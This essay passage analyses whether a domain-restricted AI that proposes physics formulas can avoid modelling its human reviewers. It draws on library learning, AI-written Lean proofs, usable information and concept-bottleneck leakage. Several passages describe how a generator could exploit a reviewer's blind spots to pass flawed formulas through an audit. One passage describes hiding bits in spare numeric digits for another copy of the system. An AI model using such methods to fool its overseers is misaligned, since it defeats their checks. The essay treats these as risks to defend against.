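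Later words build on earlier ones. DreamCoder learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, used that to find the nth largest, and used that to sort. Its sorting program makes 5 function calls when written with the learned library and 32 when written with the original primitives. Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding the 32-call version by brute force would take more than 10^72 years.

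They also gave DreamCoder numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, and started it with only arithmetic and some general list operations. After eight cycles it had learned 93% of them, along with words for adding vectors and for inverse-square laws. A system can evidently develop some of physicists' vocabulary without being given it. But the 60 laws came from revision sheets for students, so people had already selected them, much as Balogh's templates contained Schank's primitives from the start.

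Later systems changed how shared parts are found and how they are named. *babble* (2022) treats library learning as finding the smallest program that produces the same result, counting each shared part only once. *LILO* (2023) finds shared parts with a compression program called Stitch, then uses a language model to name and describe them. When Stitch extracted an expression that matches any of the five vowels, the language model named it "vowel_regex". The name is good, but a misleading one would not have changed the compression.

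*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes Librarian, a system that uses a language model to generate several ways to rewrite a group of programs around a shared library. Librarian keeps the shortest version that passes at least as many tests as the original. The researchers measured length by how probable the code is under another language model, so code that resembles what people usually write counts as short. They chose this measure over counting symbols because the shortest possible program is often incomprehensible.

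This makes the reference language a model trained on human writing. The score still looks like a description length, but it contains far more information about people than a table of points does. For a laboratory that wants to keep out models of people, Librarian is closer to a learned reader model than to a fixed vocabulary.

Librarian cut the description length of a set of competition programs by 47%. Its programs called each library function about five times on average, but 38% of the functions were used only once. Measured by symbol count alone, those functions would have added more symbols than they saved. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) found a similar problem in two other systems built on language models, which rarely reused the lemmas and functions in their libraries.

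### Whether people understand the learned words

Most of this work measures how short the programs are or how many tasks they solve. Kovačič and colleagues also asked four people to choose between the two versions in each of 19 pairs of rewritten programs, and the choices agreed best with the paper's measure of length. But the judges had co-written the paper, though they didn't know the scores, and they recorded only which version they preferred.

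In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a harder test, in which a system must teach people what it has learned, and they must then do better than they would by studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends this as a central goal and describes an experiment by Muggleton and colleagues in which a program passed the test. Participants couldn't reliably work out a relation from examples, but when given the program's learned definition, they could apply it to new cases.

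An extra word doesn't always help, though. Having "parent" in the vocabulary makes "great-grandparent" easier to define, but it helps less if "parent" appears as an unexplained code such as "p1". *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) discusses an experiment with such family relations and concludes that intermediate concepts have to mean something to the reader. In that research, students who could give an unlabelled relation its usual name also answered more questions about it correctly. Replacing names with code numbers could therefore make the system's output harder to understand unless the laboratory later restores the names.

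People can also learn concepts that no human vocabulary contains. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI and were new compared with human games. Four leading grandmasters then studied examples of the concepts, and all four improved on their earlier performance. The sample was very small, but the method is promising for a domain-restricted system because it can test whether a concept is teachable and doesn't need a model fitted to human readers first.

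### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean comes close to the arrangement the laboratory wants. People wrote the language and most of its main library, anyone can add definitions, and the kernel checks every proof. Proofs written by AI can still be hard to follow.

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares Mathlib and two other human-written libraries with four libraries that AI systems wrote with little or no line-by-line human review. The largest of the four has about 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib.

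| | Human-written libraries | AI-generated libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Facts proved inside another proof, per theorem | 0.21–0.64 | 0.81–3.22 |
| Median length of a proof | 10–17 tokens | 22–49 tokens |
| Entries that no other file can use | 1–4% | 14–37% |
| Share of text in entries used exactly once | 31–43% | 37–61% |

A mathematician can prove an intermediate fact separately as a named lemma, which other proofs can cite. The AI systems more often proved such facts inside a longer proof, where other proofs can't use them. Their language let them introduce new words, but they did so less than people do.

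Part of this difference may come from the purpose of the proofs. One-off proofs that Mathlib's community keeps outside the main library have 0.89 internal facts per theorem, about the same as some of the AI-generated libraries. But only 3.3% of their entries are closed to other files, so purpose doesn't explain the difference in the share of closed entries. Asher and Pellegrino measured the structure of the proofs and didn't test whether readers found them harder.

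Mathematicians who have worked with such proofs report difficulty. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) presents results that the AI system AxiomProver proved in Lean. Its human authors found that the Lean proofs didn't resemble the explanation they eventually published. They had to reconstruct the ideas from the code and leave out the routine details that Lean requires. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that mathematicians are unlikely to read millions of lines of Lean, and that an accompanying proof in ordinary language can be wrong even when the Lean proof is correct.

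Software can help by linking the prose proof to the formal one, as *Explorable Proofs* (2026) does for short proofs read by computer science students. The paper warns that an AI-written Lean proof may follow a different argument from the prose proof. If a link is wrong, readers may trust the mistake more because they know a formal proof lies behind it.

### Who defines the terms in a theorem

A reader can rely on the kernel to check the proof but still has to read the statement and its definitions. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured how much reading this involves in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, using ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, so a reader can skip more than 99% of the text.

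What remains is hard to read. The statement files contain 218 definitions of their own for 38 theorems, including a local version of NP, a standard class of computational problems. A local definition may be unavoidable if the shared library lacks the concept, but the reader then has to compare it with ordinary usage. The project's records label the work "agent-reviewed", and Kallel and El Louadi conclude that no human expert had checked the definitions, though the label doesn't strictly rule out an unrecorded human check.

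Four weeks after publication, mathematicians still disagreed about one of the results, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes. Its statement is only 223 lines long but has 22 local definitions, and the kernel couldn't check whether they matched what Connes meant. The critique that started the dispute was also doubtful, because it appeared to be machine-generated and commentators found an apparent error in it.

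Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Five mathematicians published a shorter, human-checked version of that disproof on the same day. Kallel and El Louadi attribute the different outcomes to the lack of human readers in August. Two results are too few to establish this, especially since one may be harder than the other. But the August files show that a language written by people can contain a large vocabulary that no person wrote or, as far as the records show, reviewed.

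### What an auditor can still check

An auditor can have a program replace any new word with its definition, no matter who supplied the word, and confirm that the formula means the same thing. The deepest entries in Mathlib can't be expanded completely, but each definition stays short, so the auditor can check one layer at a time. A new word therefore can't make a false equation pass, but its name can still mislead readers. If a file defines variance as a mean square, every theorem about "variance" will still pass the kernel.

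When people write the definitions, the auditor can ask them what they meant and compare the answer with a textbook. The auditor can also check whether a definition was written before the results it makes shorter to state. If it wasn't, the auditor can't tell from the file alone whether a physicist added the word because it was generally useful or because they disliked an earlier result.

When a program chooses words by compression, an auditor can repeat the calculation. If the copper library contained F instead of t/L², the auditor would know that something besides the length of the copper results had influenced the choice. This check gets harder as the library grows. Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that finding the single best word is NP-complete even in a very simple setting, so no known method is fast in every case. For a large library, the auditor may only be able to rerun the program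 and confirm that it produces the same words.

The auditor also has to check that the stored results include those the physicist rejected, for the same reason as with Drexler's shared library of designs. These checks don't show that people understand the words, so the laboratory would still need something like Michie's test.

When a reader model picks the words, the auditor can measure how much brevity the laboratory gave up. Choosing F over t/L² adds 6 symbols to the copper results. But the auditor can't tell from that number whether the model picked F because physicists understand it or because they stop checking once they see it. To find out, the laboratory would have to test physicists whose responses weren't used to train the model.

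Adding a word chosen by a reader model to the vocabulary also shortens every formula that uses it, so the generator's search will favour those formulas from then on. Choosing twenty words, each from 16 candidates, can pass on up to 80 bits of information about readers. The laboratory can prevent this by using the reader model's words only in the translation it shows the physicist, not in the score that guides the search.

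## Is safety lost, or only the appearance of independence from humans?

Most of these precautions assume that a list of words is less dangerous than a model of readers. A sceptic could object that both describe people, and that the list only does it less openly. The argument has four steps:

1. Whether an output is readable depends on who reads it.
2. Any rule that reliably picks out readable outputs therefore contains information about readers.
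3. Information about people is what makes human models dangerous.
4. So a fixed vocabulary is as dangerous as a learned reader model.

If this is right, a laboratory that writes its vocabulary by hand gains only the impression that its system is independent of people.

The conclusion goes further than the premises, which don't specify how much information is dangerous. But the laboratory can't defend its list just by pointing to its small size, because a choice of twenty primitives can contain more bits than Virgolin and colleagues' 2020 score, which is a learned reader model.

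### Human origins are hard to remove

Readability depends on the reader, since the law of cooling is clear to a physicist but obscure to most lawyers. Suppose the laboratory picks its vocabulary at random to avoid using any information about physicists, and one random vocabulary in a thousand suits them. If it uses the first one it draws, it has used no such information, but the vocabulary will almost certainly be useless to physicists. If it keeps drawing until physicists can read the results, its choice contains up to log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits of information about them.

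In a list of difficulties with its own proposal, *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant) acknowledges that even tasks that seem independent of people leak a little information about the motives behind them. A transit system is difficult to specify without modelling people at all, because people will use it. A puzzle leaks more if its designers adapted it to stand in for a problem about people. The paper doesn't estimate how much information leaks or explain how a system would exploit it.

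In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagined a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot sees that the vase is intact although Alice has been walking around the room. Its algorithm considers different goals Alice might have had, simulates what she would have done under each, and favours the goals that would have left the room as it is. The robot infers that Alice cares about the vase and goes around it.

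The algorithm relied heavily on what the researchers gave it. This included the rules for how the room changes when someone acts and a hand-written list of features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases. They also supplied a model of human behaviour in which people usually, but not always, choose actions that serve their goals. The researchers called the known rules and hand-written features unrealistic, and explained that without the rules it is hard to tell whether people caused a feature of the room.

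Even with this help, some information was missing. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, she would have behaved the same way whether or not she cared about it, and the robot broke it. In another room, a battery was missing and a toy train was still running. The algorithm couldn't distinguish a wish for a running train from a dislike of batteries. A vocabulary is ambiguous in the same way. If it has no word for "sine", the physicists may find sines confusing, or they may not need the word because nothing in their laboratory oscillates.

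By 2021 Garrabrant was "not too worried" about a system picking up information about people through its methods of reasoning. He told Shah that developers could take inspiration from how people make decisions, so that a system wouldn't have to discover everything by something like evolution. But he made the remark in passing and didn't argue for it. A vocabulary for readable output is a harder case, because its writers deliberately choose words to suit particular readers.

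In the discussion that followed, a listener proposed counting only the information about people that remains once a system knows physics and other background facts. This correction is sensible, and it is why a partly predictable list of twenty primitives might contain 43 bits instead of 138. Some information about readers still remains, so a fixed vocabulary isn't independent of people, and the sceptic is right about the first two steps.

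### Information that a system can't use

*Thoughts on Human Models* gives some support to the third step, that human models are dangerous because of the information they contain about people. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that a bug does less harm if the mutual information between a system's knowledge and human preferences is low. They added that, to the extent that modelling people is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. Taken literally, this would count every bit of information about people against a design.

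But a system can have information without being able to predict anything from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are practically useless to everyone else.

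Xu and colleagues therefore measure how much a piece of information, X, improves the predictions of someone with limited abilities. If V is the set of prediction methods this person can use, the usable information that X gives about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average loss when predicting Y without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss with X. The loss for each prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

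Suppose there are many laboratories, each with its own physicist and list of primitives, and half of the physicists overlook a certain flaw. Without other information, the best prediction is a 50% chance that a given physicist overlooks it, which gives a log loss of 1 bit. If the lists of primitives don't improve the predictions, the loss stays at 1 bit and the lists provide no usable information, however many bits they contain. Now suppose each laboratory also has a model fitted to its physicist's past reviews, which predicts with 90% confidence whether the physicist will overlook the flaw and is right 90% of the time. The average loss falls to about 0.47 bits, so the model provides about 0.53 bits of usable information.

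The measure favours the sceptic's case because it assumes the best available method for getting from a list to a prediction. Finding that method would require comparing many laboratories' lists with their physicists' mistakes, but a domain-restricted system has only one list and no record of the mistakes. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), which applies the same measure to the components of a model, notes that usable information can't exceed mutual information. A system may therefore be able to use very few of the 138 bits.

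A more powerful system could use more of them. Xu and colleagues show that computation can create usable information, as decryption does. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. AlphaZero began with the rules of its games and a learning method, both simple to describe, and became a large network that plays better than any person. The standard theories of information seem to imply that it learned next to nothing. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and argue that computation can increase it.

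Even a powerful system couldn't work out a physicist's blind spots from a vocabulary alone. Two physicists could write the same list of primitives and overlook different flaws, and no amount of computation on the list would distinguish them. Chess and encryption are different, because the rules of chess determine which moves are good and an encrypted message contains the plans. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) slightly supports the idea that a system needs some exposure to people. This small study reports evidence that agents trained in an environment without even simulated people don't learn human preferences.

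A system with no information about people might still learn something useful against its overseers. For example, it could work out from mathematics alone that any checker with limited time has to skip something. Another listener asked Garrabrant about an AI that reasons about agents in general, and so might attack whoever is running it without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant thought such reasoning was scary, though less so than reasoning about people, and he didn't know whether a very powerful system could do without it. Removing the fixed vocabulary and the reader model wouldn't prevent this danger, because neither causes it.

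### Ten bits about mistakes

Suppose somebody tells the system which one of 1,000 kinds of flaw the physicist never notices. That takes about 10 bits. In the earlier audit, a formula that passed had a 64% chance of being sound. If the system now puts the unnoticed flaw into all 900 flawed formulas, they all pass along with 80 sound ones, and the chance falls to

80 / (80 + 900) ≈ 8%.

The danger depends much more on what the information is about than on how much of it there is, and overlooking this is the main error in the sceptical argument. Ten bits about the physicist's mistakes can ruin an audit, while 138 bits about the physicist's favourite operations might do no harm.

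Kumar and Garrabrant drew a distinction that supports this, between what people would want on reflection and the procedures they use to evaluate things, such as approving what looks good in the time available. They used "human models" to mean models of the procedures. A system that satisfied people's considered wishes would be a success, but with audits they worried that a system would learn to satisfy the procedure instead. A reactor designer could give a system many bits of information about what a reactor must never do without revealing which pages of a safety report the inspectors skip.

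Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a result about scientists that makes the point more precise. A scientist measures 2,000 genes and reports the one with the strongest link to weight loss. Part of the reason it came first is probably luck, so the link will tend to be weaker when someone repeats the study. Russo and Zou show that the average exaggeration is at most

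σ√(2I),

where σ measures the size of the random errors and I is the mutual information, in nats, between the errors and the choice of what to report. If the choice is independent of the errors, I is zero and there is no exaggeration on average. Using information about the real effects doesn't count against the scientist. Russo and Zou call the harmful part "bad information usage".

Suppose the laboratory picks a physicist at random to rate formulas from 0 to 100, and that equally qualified physicists' ratings of the same formula follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the system's choice of formula contains one bit of information about how this physicist differs from the others, the physicist's rating will on average be at most 11.8 points higher than the average rating from all such physicists. With ten bits, the limit is 37 points. With 138 bits, it is 138 points,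 which is more than the whole scale and so guarantees nothing.

To prove that its vocabulary is safe, the laboratory would therefore have to show that hardly any of the bits in it are about the physicist's errors. Counting the bits isn't enough. The result also covers only errors that vary from one physicist to another. If all physicists skim formulas that look familiar, this habit raises the average rating too, but the limit doesn't cover it.

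### The objection from bits

Shah accepted the 2019 article's reasoning but disagreed with its main point, offering a different argument about information. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, he wrote, and each bit of information about what people want rules out half of them. The most useful AI, he argued, will get the most bits and interpret them correctly. But an AI with a good idea of what people want understands them well enough to model them. An AI without human models gets fewer bits and will be much less useful. Shah compared a voice assistant that follows rules with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

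He thought the benefit of independent audits was only a slight argument against this. He also doubted that developers could accept the loss of usefulness. That would require either strong global coordination or a single developer so far ahead of the rest that it could choose not to build the most useful AI. In 2021 he said he stood by these comments.

Shah's argument is convincing for an AI that plans a city or runs someone's errands, because whether the result is good depends mostly on facts about people, whereas in the laboratory it depends mostly on facts about the metal block. Choosing one formula from all those that can be written in 80 bits or fewer takes up to about 81 bits, but the temperature readings supply most of those bits. If a thousand short formulas still fit the readings, choosing one takes only 10 more bits, which the vocabulary can supply. Shah allowed that AI tools with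 formal specifications might be an exception of this kind, though he expected their usefulness to have an upper limit.

The objection identifies a real drawback, since a learned reader model can pick a clearer version of the cooling formula than the laboratory's symbol count does. By choosing the vocabulary, the laboratory makes its system somewhat less useful and can no longer claim that it is independent of people. Whether the system is also less safe depends on what the selector can do.

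### Five questions about a selector

The words "fixed" and "learned" describe how someone made a selector. Five other questions say more about the danger:

- **Does it predict how readers respond?** If it doesn't, it can't choose an output for its effect on them.
- **Can someone query it about an output that no reader has seen?** A search can then test thousands of outputs on the model before a person sees one.
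- **Does it update on readers' reactions?** If it does, its biases can shift as readers learn to catch them.
- **Can the generator reach it?** A generator can fit its outputs to readers only if information about them gets to it.
- **Can a person inspect it?** Someone who can read the whole selector may notice a dangerous entry and remove it.

Five hard cases show that two hand-written lists can have different answers, and that the answers for a learned score can be closer to those for a vocabulary than to those for a reward model.

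| Selector | Predicts responses | Answers queries about new outputs | Updates on reactions | Generator can reach it | A person can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen regression with five numbers | Roughly, for an average reader | Yes | No | If the search uses it | Yes |
| Hand-written table of one reviewer's reactions | Yes, including errors | If it contains general rules | No | If the search uses it | Yes |
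| Whole English dictionary | Not by itself | No | No | Yes | Each entry, but not what follows from them all |
| Library learned without reader data | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, with effort |
| Vocabulary revised after every rejection | Not by itself | Slowly, through the reviewer | Yes, through people | Yes | The words, but not always the reasons for them |

The frozen regression is Virgolin and colleagues' 2020 score. A search can query it any number of times, but a formula with a wrong constant gets the same score as the correct one, so the queries can't reveal which wrong constants a physicist would miss. In practice, the regression is nearly as safe as a handwritten list of penalties.

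A hand-written table of one reviewer's reactions is much worse, even though people wrote it and no program ever changes it. A one-page table with lines such as "accepts anything that looks like the law of cooling" and "never checks the units" is a model of a human, and of the most dangerous kind. A table that listed only past verdicts, such as "formula 17, accepted", wouldn't by itself show how the reviewer would react to a new formula, but a capable generator could look for the pattern. The laboratory's best protection is that anyone who reads the page will recognize it as a model of the reviewer and can keep it away from the generator.

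A vocabulary can undo a domain restriction without any model of readers. An English dictionary with 100,000 entries of 100 characters each takes up about 70 million bits in ASCII. It doesn't predict any particular reader's response, and it can use as many bits for "flattery" as for "friction". But a generator has to learn what the words mean to use them properly, and some of the definitions explain what flattery is and why people respond to it. A system with twenty mathematical primitives can only state a formula, while a system with English can also reassure a physicist that there is no need to check it.

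A library learned without reader data, by contrast, is probably the safest of the five against manipulation but among the least likely to be readable, because nothing in the process favours words that people understand. Suppose a program like DreamCoder finds shared patterns in instrument readings and turns them into new words. The library might become very large, but as with AlphaZero, its size would not indicate how much information it contains about people. As with Drexler's shared library, the laboratory would also have to keep the results that its physicists rejected.

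The vocabulary revised after every rejection is the most misleading case, because at any given moment it looks like an ordinary fixed vocabulary. The list can't predict whether the physicist will accept a new formula, but the laboratory shows the physicist the formula and changes the list based on the response. Together, the list, the physicist and the people who make the changes work like a slow reader model that learns from reactions.

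Statisticians have a similar problem when they reuse the same data and choose each analysis based on the results of the last. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, reviews research showing that limiting the information revealed by earlier stages also limits the bias in later ones. The laboratory could likewise limit the total information revealed across revisions. A verdict reveals at most 1 bit, and if the physicist then picks a new word from a catalogue of 1,000, the choice can add about 10 more. Ten revisions could therefore build up to 110 bits about the physicist into the vocabulary.

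The laboratory could use less of the budget by revising the vocabulary once a year, or by making each choice partly random. Russo and Zou show that picking at random from the top few results causes less bias than always picking the top one. If the physicist ranks 16 candidate words and the laboratory adds one of the top four at random, the choice reveals 2 bits about the ranking, compared with 4 bits if it always adds the top word. However, the laboratory will usually get a slightly worse word.

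### What inspecting a vocabulary proves

Someone who reads the twenty primitives and their scores can see that the list contains no verdicts and no description of a reviewer. They can also tell that the same formula will get the same score next month, unless somebody changes the list. They can recalculate the score of every candidate and confirm that the selector returned the shortest candidate that fits.

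None of this shows what the generator has learned. A selector can choose only from the formulas it receives. If a generator with a good model of humans submits sixteen formulas that all contain a flaw the physicist would overlook, the selector will correctly return the shortest, and the physicist will probably accept it. The inspector would have to check separately what the generator was trained on and whether it ever received a verdict.

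The list also doesn't show everything an output can carry. Research has found this problem in concept bottleneck models, which were supposed to reason only in human terms. Such a model estimates whether concepts chosen by people apply to an image, then uses only those estimates to reach its answer. People can read the list of concepts, so it seems that they can also understand the model's reasons.

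*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a test in which a model classifies a handwritten digit as odd or even. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) explains a version in which the only concepts are whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. If the concepts were plain yes-or-no answers, the model could classify the 4s and 5s but would have to guess the rest, so it would be right about 60% of the time. It does much better than that because it uses probabilities. It might give a slightly higher probability of being a 4 to a 9 than to a 0, and the second half of the model can then use the difference to identify digits that have no concept of their own.

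Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, by the inequality

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

In the digit example, C is the true answer to "is it a 4?", Ĉ is the model's estimate, and Y is whether the digit is odd. Leakage means that Ĉ contains more information about Y than C does. It can occur even when the concepts are unrelated to the task, and *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* found it with randomly generated concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) concludes that leakage makes a model's reasoning "effectively obscure to human overseers", to a degree that depends on how much leaks.

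The laboratory's formulas can leak information in the same way through their numbers. With a thermometer accurate to half a degree, the cooling formula fits about equally well if 0.1 is replaced by anything from 0.098 to 0.102. A generator could return 0.1003718264, whose last seven digits are unrelated to the block and can hold about 23 bits. The laboratory's score counts every number as one point, so the extra digits don't affect the score. A physicist would ignore them, but another copy of the system might use them when it reads the stored formula.

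*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that reduce leakage by passing on only yes-or-no answers. The laboratory can do something similar by rounding every number to the precision the readings justify. It should be equally careful with any comments the system attaches to a formula, since free text could carry far more information than seven spare digits. The words "tested from 0 to 30 minutes" are safe if a separate program fills in the two times and the generator can't change anything else.
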